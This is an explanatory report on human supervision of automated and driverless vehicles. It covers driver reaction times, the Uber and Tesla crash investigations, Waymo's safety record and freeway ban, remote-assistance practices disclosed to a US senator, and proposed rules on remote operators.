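|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s, average across the experiments | 82 m | 146 m |
| 3.61 s, average with a handheld device | 108 m | 173 m |
| 6.7 s, slowest driver in an experiment with 10 s notice | 201 m | 265 m |
| 25.7 s, slowest driver when nothing was urgent | 771 m | 835 m |

If the alarm sounds when the lorry is 150 metres away, the average driver just stops in time, but one holding a phone does not. To give ten seconds' notice, the car would have to recognise the problem from 300 metres away. The last row comes from a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, which also seems to be the source of the 2-to-26-second range that Calvert and colleagues use. It shows how long people take when they can choose their moment, so it is not a reaction time for emergencies.

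Drivers need time to regain full control after they first touch the brake or wheel. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, Banks, Shaw and Large's review of the ethics of partial automation, cites research in which drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels more than a kilometre in that time.

All these figures apply only when an alarm alerts the driver. A driver-assistance system that fails to detect a hazard gives no warning, so the driver begins to respond only after noticing the hazard.

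### Takeovers on real roads

Many drivers using driver assistance evidently watch what the car is doing and step in when they do not like it. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 people in everyday traffic. They reviewed the recordings by hand and excluded cases where the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. In 65.6% of the remaining takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off.

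The danger often peaked after drivers took control. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the turning point came about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off on average. Braking takes time to work, so these results don't mean that the takeover made things worse. They do suggest that a car should keep its collision protection active after it hands over, while the driver's response is still building up.

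They also compared the cars with a model of how people brake. Drivers were more likely to take over when the vehicle ahead appeared to be growing larger faster than the model would have allowed, as one would hope of a competent supervisor.

The cars in this dataset carried recording equipment based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and many of the drivers had contributed their own recordings. These drivers are probably more enthusiastic and better informed than most owners. The dataset also contains only takeovers, which is a more basic limit. It omits cases where a driver should have stepped in but didn't, which tend to turn up in crash investigations instead.

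### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber paid to watch the road and take over when necessary, was in the driver's seat.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point so that the car would not brake hard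 for false alarms, and the warning sounded with 0.2 seconds left.

Vasquez had been looking at her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact, touched the wheel just before it, and braked just after. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving.

The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's weak supervision of its operators and its lack of measures against "automation complacency" (excessive trust in a machine that usually works). Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier. A camera filmed the driver's seat, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

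Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone because Uber had designed a system whose last safeguard was one person's unbroken attention, at night, on a route the car had driven many times. It is not a pure example because Vasquez had neglected her one task.

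### The Tesla investigations

Customers who use Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, do the same supervising job without pay. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S running Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. Neither he nor the car braked. Banks and colleagues report that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute stretch, although it displayed an instruction to keep them there.

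NHTSA closed its investigation of this crash without finding a defect and pointed to the Tesla driver's prolonged distraction. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too heavily on automation, but added that Autopilot's design had allowed the Tesla driver to stay disengaged for so long.

NHTSA later moved towards the NTSB's view. In 2021 it opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles, and it had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the case in April 2024. It analysed 467 in detail, and in 211 of those the front of the Tesla had struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible for 109 crashes, and in 59 of them an attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds. That is enough time to act, going by the average figures above. NHTSA concluded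 that Tesla had paired a permissive system with weak checks on whether the driver was engaged.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings through a software update. NHTSA opened a review of that remedy in April 2024, after updated cars kept crashing. It also opened two investigations into Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable driver assistance system, one in October 2024 about crashes in poor visibility and another in October 2025 about cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. All three were still open at the start of 2026.

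A driver can also be mistaken about whether the automated system is on. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* recounts the crash of Kyle Shanahan, a football coach who had used Tesla's system for years. He bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly thinking the system was on, and the car veered into oncoming traffic. Shanahan took full responsibility. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver had also been reaching for a dropped phone, but with Autopilot engaged.

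### Does watching the driver help?

The obvious remedy after a crash like the one in Florida is for the car to check that the driver is paying attention. Older systems detect slight turns of the steering wheel, which a driver can make with one hand while reading. Cameras that track the driver's eyes and head, like those used for the EU's compulsory distraction warning, are harder to fool.

Attention warnings change how drivers behave. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, followed 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded within a few seconds, and they let fewer warnings escalate as the weeks passed. But they also learned that they could stop a warning by touching the wheel, then go back to whatever they were doing. The IIHS cautioned that the change in behaviour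 does not necessarily mean more attentive driving.

A driver who is watching the road may still fail to intervene. Trent Victor and colleagues, then at Volvo, had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour, with reminders to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to respond to an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag, and 21 of the drivers hit it. They had seen the obstacle but apparently expected the car to avoid it. A gaze-tracking camera would not have flagged these drivers, because they were looking where they should.

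Driver monitoring is therefore worth having to deter phone use and detect sleep, but it is probably much less useful against misplaced trust in the automation. Many manufacturers do not handle even phone use and sleep well. When the IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems in 2024, it gave 11 its lowest grade and none its highest.

### When a better system needs a better driver

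Carscoops relays a New York Times report that consumer systems can become more dangerous as they improve. Guy Mangiamele, whose company AMCI Testing evaluates new car technology, said that Tesla's system might go 500 or 1,000 miles before making a mistake, but that the driver would then have to be completely ready.

Whether improving an automated system makes a supervised car safer depends partly on how much less attentive the driver becomes. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one in a hundred, so one goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. An improved version makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. If the driver relaxes and misses one in twenty, one goes uncorrected every 200,000 miles, and the car is safer than before. If she misses one in five, one goes uncorrected every 50,000 miles, and the car is twice as dangerous as before. Complacency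 outweighs the improvement only if the driver's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the system's mistake rate falls.

The available crash data suggest that partial automation with a supervising driver makes little difference to safety. In 2024 the IIHS and an affiliated institute compared Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation, and found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, cuts rear-end crashes by about half. With emergency braking, the human drives and the system monitors, so each does what it is better at. Drivers keep practising the skills that Bainbridge worried they would lose, and the monitoring doesn't lapse through boredom.

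Some drivers already rely on driver assistance to make up for their own limitations. Carscoops mentions Carolyn McBride, a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night and says her car stopped her from hitting a pedestrian. She may benefit from the system, but its makers count on her to spot what it misses, and at night she may be unable to.

ETSC objects to combining more automation with full driver liability, partly on psychological grounds. Its director, Antonio Avenoso, argues in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (2026) that drivers will naturally assume a car that overtakes by itself is largely in control. The experiments support this claim, but the net effect on crashes depends on the two rates in the calculation above.

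Avenoso adds that Europeans outside the authorities have no way to find out. Manufacturers report failures and near-collisions to national approval authorities, which keep the reports confidential. The United States publishes crash reports but not the distance each system has driven, so researchers cannot calculate crash rates from them.

### Are human drivers safer overall?

Driverless taxis have covered enough miles for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. The main peer-reviewed comparison is by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists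 and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

The human benchmark came from police crash records and traffic counts for the same areas. The researchers adjusted it for the streets where Waymo's cars drive and for injury crashes not reported to the police. The second adjustment raises the human crash rate, which makes Waymo look safer by comparison, but there is good reason for it. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (2026), a British safety charity, also says that current systems under-report collisions and that near misses usually go unrecorded.

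Insurance claims are a partial check because they don't depend on whether the police attended the crash. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with its own data on human drivers and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury and 88% fewer for property damage. Compared with newer human-driven cars with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 90% and 86%, so the age of the average human's car explains little of the gap.

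Waymo's most recent figures are similar. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company puts the reduction at 95% for serious crashes and 82% for crashes that cause injury.

Differences this large are hard to explain away, even though the company supplied the mileage and helped with the analysis. On city streets, for injuries, the claim that human drivers are safer than Waymo's cars is very probably false. Several things limit how far the result reaches:

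- The benchmark is the average of all human driving, including drunk and exhausted drivers. A sober, careful person is a tougher comparison.
- Waymo chooses where and in what weather its cars run, and remote staff help them. The figures describe a whole service, not software on its own.
- They say nothing about other companies' cars.
- A car that blocks an ambulance or drives through a line of cones hasn't crashed, so it does not count.
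- The company changes its software often, so the latest version has always driven fewer miles than the total.

Fatal crash rates are harder to assess because fatal crashes are so rare. If they occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−λn). To be 99% confident that a fleet with no fatal crashes has a lower rate than human drivers, that chance must be 1% at the human rate, which requires *n* = 4.6 ÷ λ. Bryant Walker Smith did this calculation in 2012, and Banks and colleagues cite his result of 300 million miles. That result implies a human rate of about 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At a more recent American rate of about 1.2, the fleet would need to drive over 380 million miles.

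Average human drivers would have had about 0.7 fatal crashes over the 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed study, with a roughly even chance of having none. A record with no fatal crashes over that distance would therefore prove almost nothing. Waymo had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, and Walford (2026), in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*, reports that it now provides more than half a million trips a week, so its total mileage may be approaching Smith's threshold.

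But his calculation assumes no fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but crash rates of this kind include every crash a vehicle is involved in, regardless of fault. With even one fatal crash in the data, the fleet needs more miles to reach the same confidence.

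The peer-reviewed results also leave out nearly all freeway driving. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, ten months after the study period ended.

### The power to stop a fleet

The record soon looked worse on freeways. Walford describes a recall notice that Waymo filed in June 2026. Its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix six times in April, and on 18 May seven of them entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, driving between the cones. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or prioritised avoiding some other hazard. Waymo paused its freeway service in May, recalled 3,871 driving systems and changed the software. Holt (2026) reported the restart on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

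It lasted until the November incursion on Route 101 and California's freeway ban. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, even after the corrections that followed the May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin among them.

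According to Waymo, its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt on Route 101, so crash statistics would not have revealed the fault. The company's excellent injury figures did not resolve it either. Somebody had to judge that a car driving among road workers was dangerous before it hit one of them.

A driver at the wheel would probably have helped here, because a person can easily recognise cones across a lane. The specialists in Waymo's freeway test cars also have advantages over a Tesla owner, because they are paid to watch the car and their employer can check that they are doing it, although Uber could have made the same check.

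A regulator who can ground the fleet does not need quick reactions. The ban came six days after the incursion on Route 101, which would have been too late for a worker behind the cones that night, but it protects everyone who works on a Californian freeway afterwards. It also covers every car with the same fault, whereas a supervising driver can guard against the fault in only one car at a time. The drawback is that passengers lose the faster route even on days when no lane is closed.

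This power depends on honest information. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise later admitted sending NHTSA a false report that omitted the dragging.

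## What can a remote operator see, decide and stop?

A regulator takes days to stop a fleet. When nobody is at the wheel of a car, usually only a remote operator can influence it within seconds. There is no UN or federal standard for remote assistance, so American companies largely decide for themselves what their operators can see and do. Much of what the public knows about this work came out over a few weeks in early 2026, when legislators in Washington began asking about it.

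### One request from start to finish

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies that run or test autonomous vehicles. His office released their replies in one file, beginning with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from a driverless trucking company. Waymo gave the fullest description of how a request for help works.

The driving system asks a remote operator for help when it meets something ambiguous, such as a van blocking half the street, sometimes even though it could carry on alone. Waymo's software then assigns the request to a free agent who has passed the company's test for that type of question. Tesla's software also assigns requests to operators, and they cannot look in on a car whenever they like.

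What a remote operator can see and hear depends on the company. Zoox's operators see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see what the car is about to do. Motional's operators get data from the outward-facing cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin. Tesla's operators can talk to passengers who ask for help.

Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether the last passenger left the car dirty. In others, the agent answers a factual question about the scene or suggests a path around an obstacle. A Motional vehicle typically stops, sends a plan and waits for the agent to approve it or propose something else, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents can approve moves that the vehicle is not normally permitted to make. The car stuck behind double-parked vehicles in Calvert and colleagues' example needed this kind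 of approval.

A Waymo car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for a remote agent's answer, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the problem before the answer arrives. Otherwise the agent answers in "a matter of seconds" on average. The software compares any suggested path with what the sensors detect at that moment, and may follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's public videos, a car holds back from an agent's suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. After the exchange, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next car's request.

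### Moving a car that has stopped

An agent can also help move a car after a crash. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car came to rest in its lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later chose where the car should go, directing it to the kerb. The software drove it there, and it waited for the police.

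Remote help works only if the software accepts directions. Waymo has a separate tool for a car stuck in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can use it to prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only the company's Event Response Team, which handles crashes and works entirely from the United States, could move a stopped vehicle. By February 2026 the team had never used the tool outside training. If remote help fails, someone has to go to the car. Motional may send its own field staff, and on Interstate 280 a highway patrol officer drove a Waymo away.

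### Driving from a distance

Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its remote staff may drive its cars. They do so as a last resort, so that a stranded car need not wait for a first responder or a Tesla employee. An operator can take over only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. The software must first check the quality of the connection and the condition of the car. Operators can also send smaller commands, such as moving the car a short distance forwards or backwards, restarting the system or changing the destination.

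The low speed limit makes sense because the camera picture takes time to reach the remote driver, and her steering command takes time to get back to the car. If this delay, called latency, is 150 milliseconds in each direction, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 9 metres during the round trip, not counting the driver's reaction time. At 10 mph it covers about 1.3 metres.

People can adapt to long delays if the task allows them to pause. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell (1963) studied people using a mechanical hand whose movements they saw only after a delay. The operators learned to move a little, wait to see the result, and move again. This works for picking up a block, and perhaps for inching a car onto a shoulder, but not for driving through moving traffic.

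Much shorter delays also affect driving. In *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* (2019), Stefan Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive several simulated scenarios with different amounts of latency. About 300 milliseconds was enough to make them drive worse, and they became less confident in remote driving as the study went on. Fluctuating latency did not consistently make their driving worse. This was a small simulator study, so the result is a reason for caution about delays of around 300 milliseconds but doesn't establish a safety limit.

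A remote assistant who only gives advice is under less time pressure, since the car handles the braking and steering. What she sees can still be out of date by the time she answers, but if she takes several seconds to read the scene and respond, network delay is only a small part of the total delay.

### What seven companies told the Senate

Markey sent his letters on 3 February 2026, the day before a Senate hearing on autonomous vehicles (Senate Commerce Committee, *Hit the Road, Mac*, 2026). At the hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of the people who guide its cars work in the Philippines. SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) reports that lawmakers accused the company of putting Americans at risk. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican from Georgia, then wrote to the transport secretary, Sean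 Duffy, asking his department to investigate and citing road safety and national security (Carter, 2026). According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*, members of both parties supported the industry but wanted reassurance, including about its effect on jobs.

Markey, a Democrat, had asked each company 14 questions. They covered the operators' tasks, numbers, location, licences and training, the connection's delay and security, and how often the vehicles needed help. He also asked for details of any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to, and for the companies' internal rules, including the number of vehicles per operator. The table combines the replies with figures his staff obtained later and published in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

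| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | Driving licence | One-way latency, milliseconds | How often they help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Withheld | Withheld; "varies" |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Michigan | US | 100–140; 500 at worst | Withheld as confidential |
| Motional | Approve plans, suggest paths, sometimes direct a vehicle to stop | Nevada | US, except a few staff with disabilities | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Withheld |
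| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States, sites not named | US | 200 | Withheld |
| Tesla | Advise, nudge, and drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Texas and California | US, held for three years | Withheld | Withheld |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths; a few can use the 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 in the US, 250 abroad (medians) | Withheld as confidential |
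| Zoox | Assess scenes, suggest paths | United States, sites not named | US | 333 at worst | Withheld |

None of the seven disclosed how often its vehicles need help. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its driving system, because the system resolves most of them by itself. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan, and that figure would have addressed it. Waymo called the information a trade secret that would help its competitors. May Mobility said that companies measure these things differently, so its numbers might be misleading.

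Motional disclosed that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that about 6% do now because its vehicles have become better at going round them. That is encouraging, but a falling share doesn't show how often people intervene overall.

The companies said even less about whether remote assistance had ever contributed to a crash or near miss. Motional said it never had, Waymo and May Mobility treated the answer as confidential, and Tesla left the question out of its reply. Waymo also withheld its number of vehicles per operator, but the same letter gave its fleet size and the number of agents on duty, which work out to about 43 vehicles per agent.

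Senator Edward J. Markey's office was most critical of Waymo's staff in the Philippines, partly because their connection is slower. This objection is weak, because the slower connection adds about a tenth of a second in each direction to an exchange that takes seconds. The office cited Neumeier and colleagues' figure of 300 milliseconds but acknowledged that nobody has established how much latency makes remote assistance, as opposed to remote driving, dangerous.

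Their complaint about licences is more substantial. Someone who passed a driving test in the Philippines has not been tested by an American examiner on rules such as when to stop for a school bus. Waymo replied that it trains these agents in local road rules, tests them before they handle live requests and retrains them every six months. It also said that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, had audited its remote assistance in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's own guidance.

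### Testing "advice, not control"

Waymo published a blog post about its remote staff, *Advice, not control* (2026), on the day it answered Markey. In February 2026 the roughly 70 agents on duty, about half of them in the Philippines, served 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. The company rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish.

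The slogan is accurate about who performs the driving task, but advice can decide what happens. A worker who waves a lorry back isn't driving it, but if the driver cannot see behind the lorry, the worker's signal determines whether it moves. An adviser has more command when the recipient cannot check the advice.

In Austin, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent wrongly answered a question about the bus's signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) sets out the sequence from video. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, the bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The Waymo car, which was empty and approaching from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school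 bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", and the car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out.

There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. But the Waymo had stopped, as the law required, and then passed the bus because of a person's answer.

Markey's staff concluded that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. (They attributed this assurance to all seven companies, though Tesla's letter describes limits on remote commands without stating outright that its cars reject unsafe ones.) The incident probably reflects a specific limit of the safety check, which compares a proposed path with what the car detects. The check can catch a suggestion to drive into a cyclist the car has detected, but it is much less able to catch a wrong answer to a question the car asked because its reading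 of the scene was uncertain. Remote advice also has the most influence in these uncertain situations.

The senator's staff also asked whether the agent held an American licence, and whether a slow connection had shown the agent an outdated picture. The NTSB had reported four weeks earlier that the agent was in Novi, Michigan, so the staff in the Philippines were not involved. The NTSB has not published the connection's latency or explained why the agent gave that answer. The investigation is still open, and the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take one to two years (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

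Waymo cars have continued to pass school buses, and one agent's wrong answer does not explain all of the incidents. The NTSB began investigating another one, which happened in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the December 2025 recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished updating the software, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026).

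"Advice, not control" may understate what an agent can set in motion, but it is quite accurate about what an agent can stop. Waymo's letter describes no command that would let an ordinary agent halt a moving car. Even with such a command, an agent would seldom know when to use it, because agents see a car only after it has requested help. When Waymo's software fails to recognise roadworks, as it did in some of the freeway incursions that led to the June recall, nothing prompts the car to request help, so this kind of human help covers only the problems that the software detects.

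Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires more training before the agent returns to live work. That may be a reasonable way to maintain standards, but it puts the agent close to Elish's moral crumple zone if a poor camera angle or a badly worded prompt contributed to the mistake.

### How long it takes to understand a scene

Bainbridge's plant operators could come in early to learn the state of the process, but a robotaxi agent starts again with each car.

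An experiment on drivers gives some idea of how long it takes to understand a traffic situation. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road. The clips lasted 1 to 20 seconds and were shown on a monitor from the driver's point of view. After each one, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a view from above and estimated their relative speeds. They placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

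By that measure, an agent who answers in a few seconds may know roughly where the other cars are but not how fast they are moving. However, the experiment was about motorway traffic, and many remote requests come from cars that are stationary or barely moving. Some requests need no judgement of speed, such as whether a bus has its stop arms out, but the agent who answered the car in Austin got even this simpler question wrong.

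Operators who supervise many vehicles at once can also become overloaded. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulation in which each redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight while dealing with other tasks. With 16 missiles, their performance and awareness of the situation were markedly worse. The researchers suggested that performance starts to suffer when an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

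These numbers don't carry over directly to taxis, because a missile cannot pull over and wait, and a Waymo agent handles one car after another instead of keeping track of several at once. The finding about busy time is more likely to apply, because an agent who is already fully occupied cannot handle a sudden rush. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are in real time and will add staff or reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Waymo said it forecasts requests by city and time of day, but a forecast based on ordinary days would not have covered the San Francisco power cut.

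Companies also put some pressure on staff to be quick. Waymo measures agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional on whether they complete requests and how long they take. Both have good reason to, since a car waiting for an answer may be holding up traffic. But an agent who is unsure may guess when it would be better to take another ten seconds.

Remote operators' working hours vary widely. May Mobility's agents take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, in shifts of under eight hours. Those at Tesla spend about seven and a half hours at their screens. Those at Aurora work 12-hour shifts, by day or night, with breaks and a programme for reporting fatigue. The attention experiments with drivers apply only loosely to operators who answer occasional requests, because these operators, unlike drivers of level 2 cars, do not have to keep watching for a rare hazard. They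 are still likely to be tired at the end of a 12-hour night shift.

### What real command would take

A remote operator with real command would receive more than the information the car's software selects. This could mean a view of the whole scene instead of a single yes-or-no question, or an alert when a car does something odd without requesting help. If several cars drive into the same closure, a person who can see the whole fleet might recognise the fault before any car's software detects it.

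The operator would also need the authority to act on that information. Germany's technical supervisor can deactivate a vehicle at any time, and Motional's agents can direct one to stop in limited circumstances. Tesla's remote driving doesn't provide this power, because an operator can take over only once the car has almost stopped. There is a reasonable argument for withholding a stop command, since an operator acting on a delayed picture could halt a car in a fast lane for no good reason. A better design would have the command trigger a controlled stop in a safe place, with the software controlling how the car stops. An intruder might also use any power given to a remote operator, which Aurora gives as a reason for having no remote controls in its trucks.

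Reaching a safe state cannot depend entirely on the network. Aurora, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox all described vehicles that do so by themselves if the connection fails. The IMO's code and the EU's machinery rules contain much the same provision, so this is better evidence of sound engineering than of reliance on remote operators, which is how Markey's staff interpreted it. Where the vehicle stops is a harder question. After the San Francisco power cut, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked for more data on unexpected stoppages and their effect on emergency crews, Smart Cities Dive reported.

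The operator also needs time to think. The vehicle can provide some of it if it can wait somewhere harmless, and so can having enough colleagues on duty, though how many is a question of cost as well as safety. The law professor Matthew Wansley argues that remote staff are critical to safety whether they advise the vehicle or drive it, and the risks he lists include fatigue, misreading the scene and a surge in requests (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers*, 2026). He proposes emergency simulations, adversarial audits that look for weaknesses, and emergency geofencing to keep vehicles out of an affected area. Simulating a power cut would have been a good way to test Waymo's staffing before a real one happened.

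### Proposed American rules

The most developed federal proposal is in the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill that covers autonomous trucks and buses in interstate commerce but not ordinary robotaxis. The House transport committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes its main provisions. Despite that title, the full House had not voted on the bill.

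Remote drivers would need the qualifications and licence to drive a commercial vehicle, and time spent monitoring one would count as driving time. Remote drivers and the dispatchers of driverless vehicles would have to be in the United States. A new committee, including members from labour and industry, would advise on how many vehicles one person can be responsible for without reducing public safety. Vehicles carrying mainly children, such as school buses, or certain hazardous materials would still need a human on board.

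The scope of these rules depends on whether giving advice counts as driving. According to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026), the licence requirement covers remote assistants as well as remote drivers. Peters and colleagues quote narrower wording from part of the bill, which refers to "remote assistants performing covered aspects of the dynamic driving task". Aurora says its specialists perform no part of that task. If regulators agreed, some of the requirements might not apply to them. Otherwise, Aurora might have to change its 12-hour shifts, because federal rules generally allow truck drivers 11 hours of driving before a long rest.

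The bill's future is uncertain. After the Democrats won the House in November 2026, campaigners asked them to abandon it, partly because they thought it would put untested autonomous vehicles on the road too quickly. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee, has said he will not start from scratch.

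Other proposals would cover robotaxis. When he released his findings in March, Markey announced a bill with standards for where remote operators work, their qualifications, the latency of their connections and what companies must report (Capitol Releases, 2026). In July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which supporters say would set national standards to keep autonomous vehicles from obstructing emergency crews. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that San Francisco's leaders back it.

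In Washington, DC, a revised bill of 9 November would let the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles limit remote operators' hours, set the ratio of operators to vehicles and require operators to hold a driving licence (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). A limit on vehicles per operator would do more than a licence requirement to give operators time to think, if the city bases it on the days when operators are busiest rather than on an average day.

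Most of these provisions concern who the operator is, where she sits and how long she works. They are easier to write and check than a rule about what she can make the vehicle do. The agent in Novi worked in the United States, so the rules on location would not have changed the answer that sent the car past the bus.

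## Who can send commands to a connected vehicle, and how is that kept secure?

A remote operator can respond to a car's request for help only because the car has a data link, usually over the mobile phone network. Outsiders might be able to use the same link to break in. Removing it would keep them out, but it would also stop remote operators from helping the car and the manufacturer from repairing faulty software remotely.

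Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding region, runs electric buses built by the Chinese company Yutong. Removing a bus's SIM card immediately disconnects it from the internet, Bus-News reports. With a driver on board, little is lost, because mechanics can maintain the software at the depot. On a driverless bus, removing the card would also cut off the remote supervisor.

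### Who may lawfully influence a vehicle

The owner of a vehicle can start it, choose where it goes and often lock it from a phone. A fleet operator assigns trips and can take vehicles out of service. The manufacturer can change how vehicles behave by sending a software update, as Waymo did in its November 2026 recall. This is the most far-reaching power, since one update can make a lasting change to every vehicle of a model.

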